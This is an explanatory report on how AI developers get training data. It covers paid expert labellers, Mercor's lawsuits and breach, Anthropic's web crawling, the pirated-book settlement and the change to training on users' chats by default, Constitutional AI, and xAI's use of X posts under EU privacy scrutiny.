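- Stumpers are requests that the current model fails. They keep the client from paying for lessons the model has already learned.
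- Simulated workplaces give a model realistic material to work with. A team of consultants, for example, might write a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks for a fictional mining company that is considering a move into data centres. Another team then looks for tasks in this setting that the model cannot do.

### Pay and working conditions

Recruiters advertise high rates for some of this work. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts pay for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. The table combines figures from Dzieza; PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting; and InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026), which describes a single Mercor listing.

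| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Financial advice | $90 to $150 | InvestmentNews |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

The financial advisers' tasks include checking how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk tolerance and plans retirement withdrawals. According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

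Advertised pay for "expert" labellers varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count of listings by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026. Surge AI, a large labelling company, offered $300 an hour, while Volga Partners offered $24. Some of that gap probably reflects different tasks and levels of seniority, but a developer that reports using professionals could have bought work at either end of the range.

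Advertised rates are also a poor guide to what people earn over a year. Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that their projects paid less and demanded more over time. One writer lost a well-paid project within days of joining it. Mercor dismissed thousands of people from the Instagram project, then invited them to do the same job for 24% less. Software tracked workers' computers, and some workers switched it off and worked unpaid to meet their targets.

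This pressure can spoil the data. A retail expert at first had eight hours to write each stumper, then five, then three and a half. The expert began asking chatbots for ideas and used another chatbot to make the result sound human. Labelling companies forbid this because their clients are paying for human knowledge. When workers do it anyway, synthetic data enters the training set recorded as expert writing.

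### Ownership and security

Outsiders have little chance of tracing this material. Mercor's workers usually know the customer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to describe the work in detail. Even the client may not know what an expert has copied. For example, a consultant who writes documents for a simulated company could easily adapt slides that belong to a former employer.

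Plaintiffs in a California class action allege that Mercor's work involved training clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. They also allege that Mercor trained AI models on recorded job interviews and gave clients data from its monitoring of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

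Labelling companies also have legal disputes over customer information. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). Scale AI accused a former executive of downloading more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and sharing them with Mercor, the executive's new employer.

Because several developers use the same supplier, one security failure can expose them all. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was among those affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the possible loss of personal data and developers' training methods, and a class action covering more than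 40,000 people. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* reports that OpenAI continued working with Mercor but investigated whether its datasets had leaked, and said the breach had not affected its users' data.

A developer can reduce these risks by employing labellers itself, as xAI does with the staff it calls tutors.

### Whether expert labels are worth the price

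For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened the labellers who produced its training data but not a second group that checked the results, which incidentally allows a test of whether screening mattered. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%, and the two groups had similar preferences between models. Screening therefore did not visibly improve consistency on everyday requests. The higher agreement doesn't mean the unscreened labellers' judgements were better, since people can agree on a wrong answer. The screening also tested sensitivity and writing, not professional knowledge.

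Specialists do not always agree either. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as the contractors did. Two lawyers may weigh the parts of a brief differently, and if one of them writes the rubric, it won't show their unresolved disagreement.

Deas and colleagues offer stronger evidence for the value of expertise. Native speakers helped them check texts that a classifier had confidently labelled as African American English, and found no features of the dialect in most of them. The check was small, covered only one classifier and did not compare native speakers with other people.

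Whether a developer should pay for experts depends on how often cheaper labellers are right. A developer could hire nine people at $16 an hour for less than the $150 an hour that Mercor offered financial advisers, and take a majority vote. If each person is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 95% of the time. On a hard question of tax law, where a plausible wrong answer might persuade most people, each might be right only 40% of the time. The majority would then be right 27% of the time, and hiring more people would lower that figure.

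Real labellers share misconceptions, so voting helps less than these figures suggest, even on easy questions. Grading by a model, which Anthropic uses for part of its training, costs even less but has a similar weakness, because a model repeats the same mistake on every question of the same kind. The case for hiring experts is therefore good where most people cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, but weak for tone, clarity and simple instructions. OpenAI's account of the professionals' work does not compare GPT-6 Astra with a model trained without that work, so it is unknown how much they improved it.

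## Anthropic's sources: web pages, books, users' chats and model feedback

In 2022, Anthropic published its method of using a model to grade answers, but it has disclosed much less about the text that Claude learns from. The fullest list of sources is in Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

| Kind of source | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, collections from the sites GitHub and Hugging Face, mathematics, captioned images |
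| Licensed data | Text and images, with no licensor named |
| Other private data | Datasets on "diverse domains and content types" |
| Own crawls | Pages that ClaudeBot copied between March 2024 and July 2026 |
| User data | Chats, coding sessions and feedback, plus employees' use of unreleased models |
| Synthetic data | Output from language, vision and speech-to-text models |
| Other | "Acquired physical texts" |

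The total is more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so ClaudeBot could have supplied most of the text or very little. The entry for synthetic data includes output from a speech-to-text model, so some of this "synthetic" text is probably transcribed human speech. Anthropic does not say whose recordings it used.

Anthropic discloses even less about what it removes. It describes its measures against illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", and it has published experiments on removing weapons material. It has not described a toxicity filter for Claude's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether it removed the kinds of text that Google removed from C4 with a word list.

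### ClaudeBot and the Reddit lawsuit

Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, copies text and images from pages that anyone can open. Anthropic says it avoids pages behind paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots), and waits between visits if a site's owner asks for a delay. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 summary that the crawler follows robots.txt "where appropriate", but doesn't explain when that would be inappropriate. It makes the same promise without the qualification in its privacy notice on training.

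Anthropic trains on Common Crawl's archive, and Common Crawl uses its own crawler, CCBot. To keep the wart page out of Claude, the health site's owner would therefore have to block both ClaudeBot and CCBot in robots.txt. The EU form also has a question about which opt-outs a developer's outside suppliers honour, but Anthropic's answer covers only ClaudeBot.

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, disputes that Anthropic respects such limits. It sued in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, sets out the claims, all of them under California law:

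- **Breach of contract.** Scraping broke the user agreement, which applies to anyone who uses the site.
- **Unjust enrichment.** Anthropic profited from the posts without paying for them.
- **Trespass to chattels.** The bots put a load on Reddit's servers.
- **Interference with contract.** Anthropic prevented Reddit from keeping its privacy promises to users.
- **Unfair competition.** Anthropic's conduct broke California's law on business practices.

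None of these is a copyright claim. Reddit would struggle to bring one, because its users own their posts and give the site only a licence. Anthropic argued that the dispute was still about copying, so federal copyright law should override the state claims. Winning that argument would have helped Anthropic a great deal, because fair use, the defence AI companies rely on in copyright cases, is not a defence to breach of contract.

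Copyright law overrides a state claim only if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects the same rights as copyright. Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's posts probably meet the first condition, but found that every claim depended on something besides copying, such as a broken promise or strain on the servers. In March 2026, Thompson returned the case to the San Francisco court where Reddit had filed it.

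Thompson also wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but the order decided only which court would hear the case and relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that the user agreement allows bots on the site but forbids scraping, while calling the contract itself "an allegation of a bargain". Rijo reported no ruling on the merits by September 2026.

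Paying to license the posts might have avoided the problem behind the privacy claim. Reddit says it notifies licensees when a user deletes a post. A company that scraped the post gets no such notice and could keep training on it for years.

### Pirated books and scanned books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on their books. Their case, Bartz v. Anthropic, made public how the company had built its book collection. According to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic got its first books from pirate libraries, websites that share books without permission.

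| Date | Pirate library | Copies downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Books3 | 196,640 |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis | At least 5 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | At least 2 million |

In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books in other ways. The company spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away.

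Anthropic kept pirated and purchased books in one central library and copied selections from it into the training data for various models. It kept the pirated copies even after deciding never to train on some of them again, and this mattered in court.

### Why the judge separated training, scanning and piracy

US law lets people copy copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Anthropic wanted Alsup to judge all its copying by its final purpose, training. Alsup instead considered separately why Anthropic had made each set of copies.

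| What Anthropic did | Alsup's decision | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models on books | Fair use | The models used the books to learn to write new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies |
| Scanned books it had bought | Fair use | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed, and it did not share the scans |
| Downloaded pirated books for its library | Not fair use | Keeping a permanent library was a separate purpose from training, and each download took the place of a sale |

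The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well, since copyright does not protect an author from new competitors. The court called the use "exceedingly transformative" and found no harm to the market for the originals (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models*).

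On Alsup's reasoning, a scanned copy of a novel was lawful and a pirated copy unlawful because of where each came from, even though both contain the same words and a model would learn the same things from either.

However, Alsup did not settle whether training on pirated copies is fair use. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that he hinted it might not be, in a passage that does not bind other courts. Anthropic argued that training is fair use however a company obtained the books, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight*. A ruling on Meta by another judge in the same district, two days after Alsup's, gave Anthropic some support because it considered the downloading together with the training it was for. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reports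 that Anthropic asked the appeals court to resolve the conflict between the two rulings, but the company settled before the court ruled.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's decision on piracy left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the copying was wilful. Alsup let the three authors represent everyone whose books came from Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror and met certain conditions. Anthropic warned that potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars would force it into an unfair deal, according to Mondaq's *Why Anthropic's Copyright Settlement Changes the Rules for AI Training*.

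In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The list of works filed with the court has 482,460 titles, far fewer than the seven million files, because many files were duplicates and the class included only books with a timely US copyright registration. The amounts at stake for those titles were:

- Legal minimum: 482,460 × $750 = $362 million
- Settlement: $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book before legal fees
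- Legal maximum: 482,460 × $150,000 = $72 billion

In *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, Ghaffary quotes Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who put the average price of a book at about $20 and said, "They should've just bought them." At that price, seven million books would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Scanning them would have added to the cost and delayed Anthropic while it was racing to catch up with OpenAI.

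Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the settlement has final approval, with about $101.5 million set aside for the authors' lawyers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records a $450 million payment in August 2026. The last $450 million was due in September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the deadline forward to about 20 December. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the first payments, of about $2,203 a book, were scheduled for late November. They cover roughly 70% of each award, about the same as the share of the total that Anthropic had already paid.

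Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries. The deal settles claims about Anthropic's past conduct, but it does not license future training or cover anything Claude writes.

The Opus 5 summary's line about "acquired physical texts" fits the buying and scanning that Alsup ruled lawful. Anthropic does not say how many books this covers or name any of them, so authors can't use the summary to find out whether Claude was trained on their work. If Anthropic bought a used copy, the book's author earned nothing from that sale.

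### Other authors and publishers

Anthropic's answer to copyright complaints has changed little since 2023. *Facing UMG Lawsuit, Anthropic Tells Copyright Office* (2023) reports that the company told the US Copyright Office that training copies text only for "performing a statistical analysis of the data", not to reuse authors' expression by communicating it to users. In its brief in the Bartz case, Anthropic (2025) added that licensing was "not a practicable approach" to assembling the data for Claude.

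The argument about licensing is strong for the open web, where nobody could track down the owners of billions of pages. It is weaker for books, which mostly come from known publishers. OpenAI had already signed deals with major publishers when Anthropic settled, but Ghaffary reported that Anthropic had disclosed none. Anthropic later said that it has licensed some text and images, which suggests that licensing is practical for part of the data, though perhaps a small part.

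The "statistical analysis" argument is hardest to defend for song lyrics, because a chatbot that recites a song communicates the writer's expression to users. Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics in October 2023. Anthropic removes duplicates partly to make Claude less likely to reproduce its training text, which implies that Claude sometimes can. Alsup's ruling is little help to the company because it did not address Claude's output. At a hearing in the publishers' case, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

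The piracy findings have also led to new claims. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that Universal, Concord and other publishers filed a second lawsuit in January 2026, accusing Anthropic of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download their compositions from pirate libraries. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley want nearly $50 million and allege that Anthropic removed information identifying the works, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*.

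Some authors left the Bartz settlement to sue on their own. *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, an announcement of one such case, describes claims over nearly 500 works at up to $150,000 each. That maximum is about 48 times what the settlement pays per work, but the authors could also get nothing. Anthropic argues that one group of authors who opted out missed the three-year limit for copyright claims (Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). The downloads took place in 2021 and 2022, so much depends on when the three years began. Federal courts in California generally count from when the owner learned of the copying or should have, and few authors could have known what was in Anthropic's private library.

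Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training. It expressed the same doubt about open-source software licences, which matters for Claude because ClaudeBot collects open-source code. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), a post on a blog about AI lawsuits, reproduces the passage.

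### Users' chats

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if the user had switched on a setting that allowed it. Under a policy announced in August 2025, it trains on them unless the user switches the setting off. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that this change matched the practice of other major AI companies.

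The change applied to free and paid personal accounts, including coding sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic excluded its business, government and education plans, and customers who use Claude through its programming interface. It also excluded old chats unless the user resumed them. If a user allows training, Anthropic can keep the data for five years instead of the usual 30 days.

Wheeler points out that even after a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations that it flags for safety review or that the user reports as feedback. Pressing the thumbs-down button under a bad answer may therefore give Anthropic the conversation to train on.

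Anthropic's privacy notice still refers to chats where the user "has opted into" training. That wording fits the old policy better than the new one, under which users who leave the setting unchanged agree by default. Many people never change a default, so the switch probably gave Anthropic much more data, but the company has not published how many users opted out. Because of the exclusions, large employers' work is mostly missing from this data, while hobbyists, students and freelancers are well represented.

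### Replacing human judgements of harm

In 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Yuntao Bai published Constitutional AI, a method for training a chatbot to avoid harm without asking people to judge which answers are harmful. The "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles, such as choosing the answer that a wise and ethical person would give. Training had two stages. In the first, a model corrected its own answers:

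1. The team took a model that labellers had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it a prompt designed to provoke a bad answer. In one example, the prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app.
2. It showed the model a principle picked at random and asked it to criticise its own answer. The model pointed out that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
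3. It asked the model to rewrite the answer to fix the problem, then repeated the criticism and rewriting, for four rounds in all.
4. It fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the next stage, a model took over the labeller's job of comparing answers:

1. The newly trained chatbot wrote two answers, A and B, to each provocative prompt.
2. Another model read both answers with a randomly chosen principle and picked the one that fitted it better.
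3. The team trained a reward model on these verdicts, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness.
4. It used the reward model in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

A labeller's ranking of two answers shows which is better but not how sure the labeller was. A model's verdict can include its confidence. Suppose the judging model gives a probability of 0.60 to replying "A" and 0.15 to replying "B", with the rest going to other words. Then

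weight on A = 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8

The reward model learns from that weight. If *p* is the probability it gives to A being the better answer, then

loss = −0.8 × ln(*p*) − 0.2 × ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest when *p* is 0.8, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4. With OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT, by contrast, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, even if the labeller could barely choose between the answers. Bai's team found that these graded verdicts worked better than all-or-nothing ones.

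The reward model learned from 182,831 harm comparisons generated by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people still supplied more than two-fifths of the total. With this method, workers didn't have to choose the less harmful of two answers, but people had still written 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbot as less harmful than earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, tending to explain an objection instead of just declining to answer. Part of its lead probably arose because the team asked crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer a thoughtful harmless answer to an evasive one, whereas the earlier chatbots had learned from people who often rewarded evasion. The experiment is good evidence that a model can replace people in judging harm, but weaker evidence that it judges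 harm better than they do.

The principles are easier to read and change than thousands of unexplained rankings. But they don't settle hard cases, because how the judging model applies "ethical" to a particular answer depends on what it learned from its own training data.

### Anthropic's labellers and the Surge AI list

Anthropic still uses both people and principles. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers Claude 4 and contains the company's answers to the center's survey. Anthropic says it gets human-made data from its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors". Workers on outside platforms choose between answers, test the model's safety and try to make it misbehave. Anthropic says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts include wellbeing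 standards for this work. In those answers, it does not name the vendors or give pay rates or workers' locations, and it treats further details of its human-made data as proprietary.

A spreadsheet in a public Google Drive folder accidentally revealed the name of one of Anthropic's vendors, the labelling company Surge AI. Business Insider found the spreadsheet in July 2025. It listed websites that workers could use, and others they had to avoid, while writing prompts and answers to fine-tune Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* gives the numbers and some examples, and beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes the original report.

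| | Number of sites | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | More than 120 | Harvard University, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic, the National Institutes of Health, the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| Barred | More than 50 | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Reddit, Stanford University, the publisher Wiley |

Anthropic said it had not known about the list and that a vendor had created it "without our involvement". Surge AI declined to comment on that point, but took the document offline. Neither company explained why the list barred particular sites. Tom's Guide suspects worries about copyright, which would make sense for newspapers and a publisher that sell their content, but are a less obvious reason to allow Harvard and bar Stanford.

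If Anthropic's account is right, a supplier decided which sources Claude's fine-tuning answers could draw on, and Anthropic did not know. Surge AI also gave its workers rules on what a chatbot should say. Futurism describes guidelines from July 2024 that cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content. They were for contractors whom Surge AI hires through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. A developer can write its own principles carefully and still train on answers that reflect a supplier's rules.

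The list applied only to what workers looked up while writing fine-tuning data, so text from a barred site could still have been used in Claude's pretraining. Surge AI told its workers to avoid Reddit, for example, but Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times.

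## xAI's Grok: posts from X and in-house tutors

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, when Elon Musk controlled both companies. Because of the purchase, xAI can train on posts from X without the risk of being sued by the network. Reddit, by contrast, is suing Anthropic over posts that Anthropic's crawler allegedly copied.

X gives xAI text that is minutes old, in many languages, with a record of who replied to whom and how many people liked each post. If users publish 500 million posts a day and the average post is 30 tokens long, X produces about 15 billion tokens a day, or 5.5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as Olmo 3's pretraining text, though spam, repetition and one-word replies would make the usable amount far smaller. xAI does not need to scrape the posts, and X can restrict rivals' access to them. In June 2025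 X changed its rules for outside developers to forbid training AI models on its posts.

The claimed permission comes from X's terms of service, which have expressly allowed the company to train AI on users' posts since November 2024. Users who accept the terms license their own writing, but they cannot give permission on behalf of other people named in their posts. In Europe, the terms also don't settle whether a company may use the personal information in a post.

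### What xAI discloses about Grok 4.5

xAI long published almost nothing about its data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave the company zero on all 20 questions about training data, including its sources, crawler, filters and labellers.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It lists social media posts, images and videos as part of this material, and states that xAI does not train on data from X users who have opted out.

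Five weeks later the company, by then renamed SpacexAI, issued a second version to cover Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned form of the same model. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is more specific in several places.

| | 8 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | "Social media posts" | "X social media posts" |
| Main crawled sites | Research, patent, legal and government sites, document-sharing and community sites | Similar, but with X named as an example |
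| Opt-outs | X users who opted out of training | The same, plus web pages with instructions against training |
| Pirate sites | Not mentioned | A US government list of piracy sites helps to decide which sites to leave out |
| Synthetic data | From the company's own models, including Grok | From its own models, including Grok 4.3, partly to fill gaps where real data is scarce |
| Data made by people | The company and third parties create it | Employees and tutors also create it where nothing suitable exists |
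| Coding tools | Not mentioned | Anonymised data on how people work in Cursor, a coding tool, for Grok 4.6 |

The August version is the better evidence that Grok trains on X, but it doesn't show whether posts supply 1% of the training text or half of it. xAI names X in its answer about crawled sites, although it owns the network and doesn't need to crawl it.

The opt-out also has gaps that neither version explains. If another user copies text from an opted-out user's post into their own, xAI could still train on the copy. Opting out also has no effect on a model that has already finished training.

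xAI describes its filtering only in general terms. It filters for "quality and safety", reduces the amount of personal information, and uses keyword rules and classifiers to remove illegal content. The choice of filters matters more for posts than for most text. X has a lot of slang, dialect and everyday argument, which are scarce in other training data. A standard filter could discard much of this material, while a looser one would let in more abuse. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored tweets in African American English below transcribed speech.

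### The Irish case against X

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, including public posts under a person's name. Ireland's regulator enforces the GDPR against X for the whole EU because X has its European headquarters in Dublin.

X used Europeans' posts to train Grok from 7 May to 1 August 2024, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. X included users by default. They could opt out from May, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*, but only if they knew about the training. In August, the data privacy regulator asked Ireland's High Court to intervene. X pledged on 8 August to stop using the posts and made the pledge permanent the following month, and the regulator closed its case.

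Accounts differ on what X had promised. Engadget describes a permanent end to training Grok on EU users' public posts. The regulator's August 2024 announcement covered only the posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. A promise limited to those posts would leave X free to resume training on others. The Grok 4.5 summary fits this narrower reading better, since it lists an exclusion for users who have opted out but no general one for Europeans.

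Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry on 11 April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used EU users' public posts to train Grok. It is also examining how open X was with users about this, and whether X respected "purpose limitation", the rule that a company can't freely reuse data it collected for something else. That rule makes old posts a problem, because people who joined Twitter in 2012 didn't do so to train a chatbot. The regulator can fine X up to 4% of its global revenue (Reuters, *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*, 2025).

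X had answered several rounds of questions by the end of 2025, but the Data Protection Commission was still gathering information, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). No decision is public. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into Grok's output rather than its training data, covering sexualised images that Grok had apparently made of real people, including children.

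The regulator has acted faster on newer kinds of data. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that X confirmed it had suspended the practice. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), from 4 December, reports that several unnamed companies had planned to train on private messages that users' agents could open, and have now agreed not to. The regulator states that such training breaks the GDPR, but it has not said whether training on public posts does.

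### Meta's posts and the Cologne ruling

Meta also wanted to train on public posts, but consulted Ireland's Data Protection Commission first. The regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) gives the timeline. Meta described its plan for Facebook and Instagram in March 2024 and paused it that June after the regulator raised concerns. European regulators issued a joint opinion on AI training that December. Meta then revised the plan and began training on 27 May 2025.

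The revised plan covered only adults' public posts. Meta notified users, gave them more time to respond, made its objection form easier to use, and agreed to remove identifying details and filter the data. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), guidance from the German regulator Datenschutz Hamburg, says the plan included old public posts, comments, photos and videos as well as new ones. It warns that nobody can yet remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, so a late objection protects a user only from future training.

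A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block Meta's training, and the court refused on 23 May 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that Meta did not need consent because it could rely on a "legitimate interest", which the GDPR accepts if the interest is real, the data is necessary for it and the users' own interests do not outweigh it. The court accepted that developing and selling an AI assistant was a real interest. It also accepted that the data was necessary, because Meta had considered synthetic data and other alternatives and they would not work as well. In weighing users' interests, the court counted in Meta's favour that it removed names and telephone numbers, let people object beforehand, and used only material that anyone could already see.

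The court also decided that users could expect AI training on anything they posted after 26 June 2024, when Facebook told them of its plans. For earlier posts, Meta's case depends more on its other safeguards.

The ruling extends to sensitive information that users publish, such as health data, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. For example, if someone posts a photograph of a wart and asks whether to see a doctor, Meta may train on that post under the ruling. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

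The decision helps xAI's legal position only somewhat. The court ruled on an urgent request in one country about one company's safeguards. Meta had also given users a year's notice, while X gave much less before it began training in 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission insists that it has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant. It told Meta to evaluate its own safeguards and expected a report in October 2025, but later wrote that the report was due once Meta had completed a training run with European data. It is therefore still unknown whether those safeguards work.

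Privacy measures can reduce coverage, just as toxicity filters can. LinkedIn, which told the Irish regulator in March 2025 that it planned to train on members' data, agreed to use less of it and to filter out sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content. The filter keeps members' union affiliation out of the model, but it also reduces how much the model learns about unions from the people in them.

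### xAI's tutors

xAI employs many of its own labellers, whom it calls tutors, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on outside suppliers. Tutors write answers, grade Grok's and hold conversations with it. According to SpacexAI, they also use the company's models to generate text and audio conversations for training, so some of their work is part human and part synthetic.

In February 2025 Business Insider described leaked training documents that told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. The documents also advised that Grok should not raise subjects such as racism, Islamophobia or antisemitism unless a user asked. Every developer has to give labellers some idea of what a good answer is, and OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers. But instructions like xAI's can shift a chatbot's politics without any change to its pretraining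 data. If tutors consistently mark down answers for sounding "woke", a reward model trained on their grades will learn to score such answers lower. Nobody outside xAI has measured how large the effect was in Grok.

Some tutors also had to review sexual and illegal material. Business Insider (2025) reported in September that workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. xAI had given Grok a flirtatious avatar that could undress, an "unhinged" mode and a "spicy" setting for images and video. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told the publication that a company which doesn't draw a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Labellers can reject a sexual picture at a glance if the developer bans all such content, but if it allows some, they have to examine the picture closely enough to decide whether it is legal.

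These tutors saw some of the same kinds of material as the Kenyan workers who labelled abuse for OpenAI. Because xAI employs them directly, it has more control over their working conditions than OpenAI had over those at Sama, but it has disclosed little about how it uses that control. Stanford CRFM found no information on the tutors' pay, location or protections.

In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 tutors, about a third of the team, according to Business Insider. Most were generalists. The company told staff it was prioritising specialists and announced that it would increase their number tenfold, hiring in fields such as science, finance and medicine. Before the cuts it had tested tutors to sort them into roles, including some for Grok's personality and behaviour.

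OpenAI made a similar shift towards professionals, which makes sense for questions of medicine or tax. The case for using professionals is weaker for everyday conversation. OpenAI's unscreened labellers agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones did, and a doctor has no special expertise in judging whether a joke is cruel. xAI has published no comparison of models trained before and after its own shift.

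### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

On 21 June 2025, Musk wrote on X that there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. He said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then train on the result. He also asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true.

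There is no public evidence that xAI carried out the plan in full. In both versions of the Grok 4.5 summary, xAI names public internet material as its main source. It reports using its own models to generate text for particular purposes, which could include some rewriting, but it does not describe replacing the corpus. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and the closest publicly visible thing to the plan. The summary does not list Grokipedia as a source.

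A full rewrite would take a lot of computation. By the usual estimate, a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to read or write one token, and 6*N* to train on one. Reading a corpus and writing a new version of the same length would therefore take about 4*N* operations per token, two-thirds of the computation needed to train a model of that size on the new version.

It could also make the data worse. Suppose a share *e* of the statements in a corpus are false, Grok corrects a share *c* of those, and it wrongly changes a share *w* of the true ones. Then

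share false after rewriting = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

If 2% of the statements are false and Grok corrects 80% of them, 0.4% of the corpus remains false from the original errors. If Grok also makes 1% of the true statements false, the total falls from 2% to about 1.4%, but if it makes 2% of them false, the total rises to about 2.4%. As with toxicity filters, small error rates matter because most of the original text was sound.

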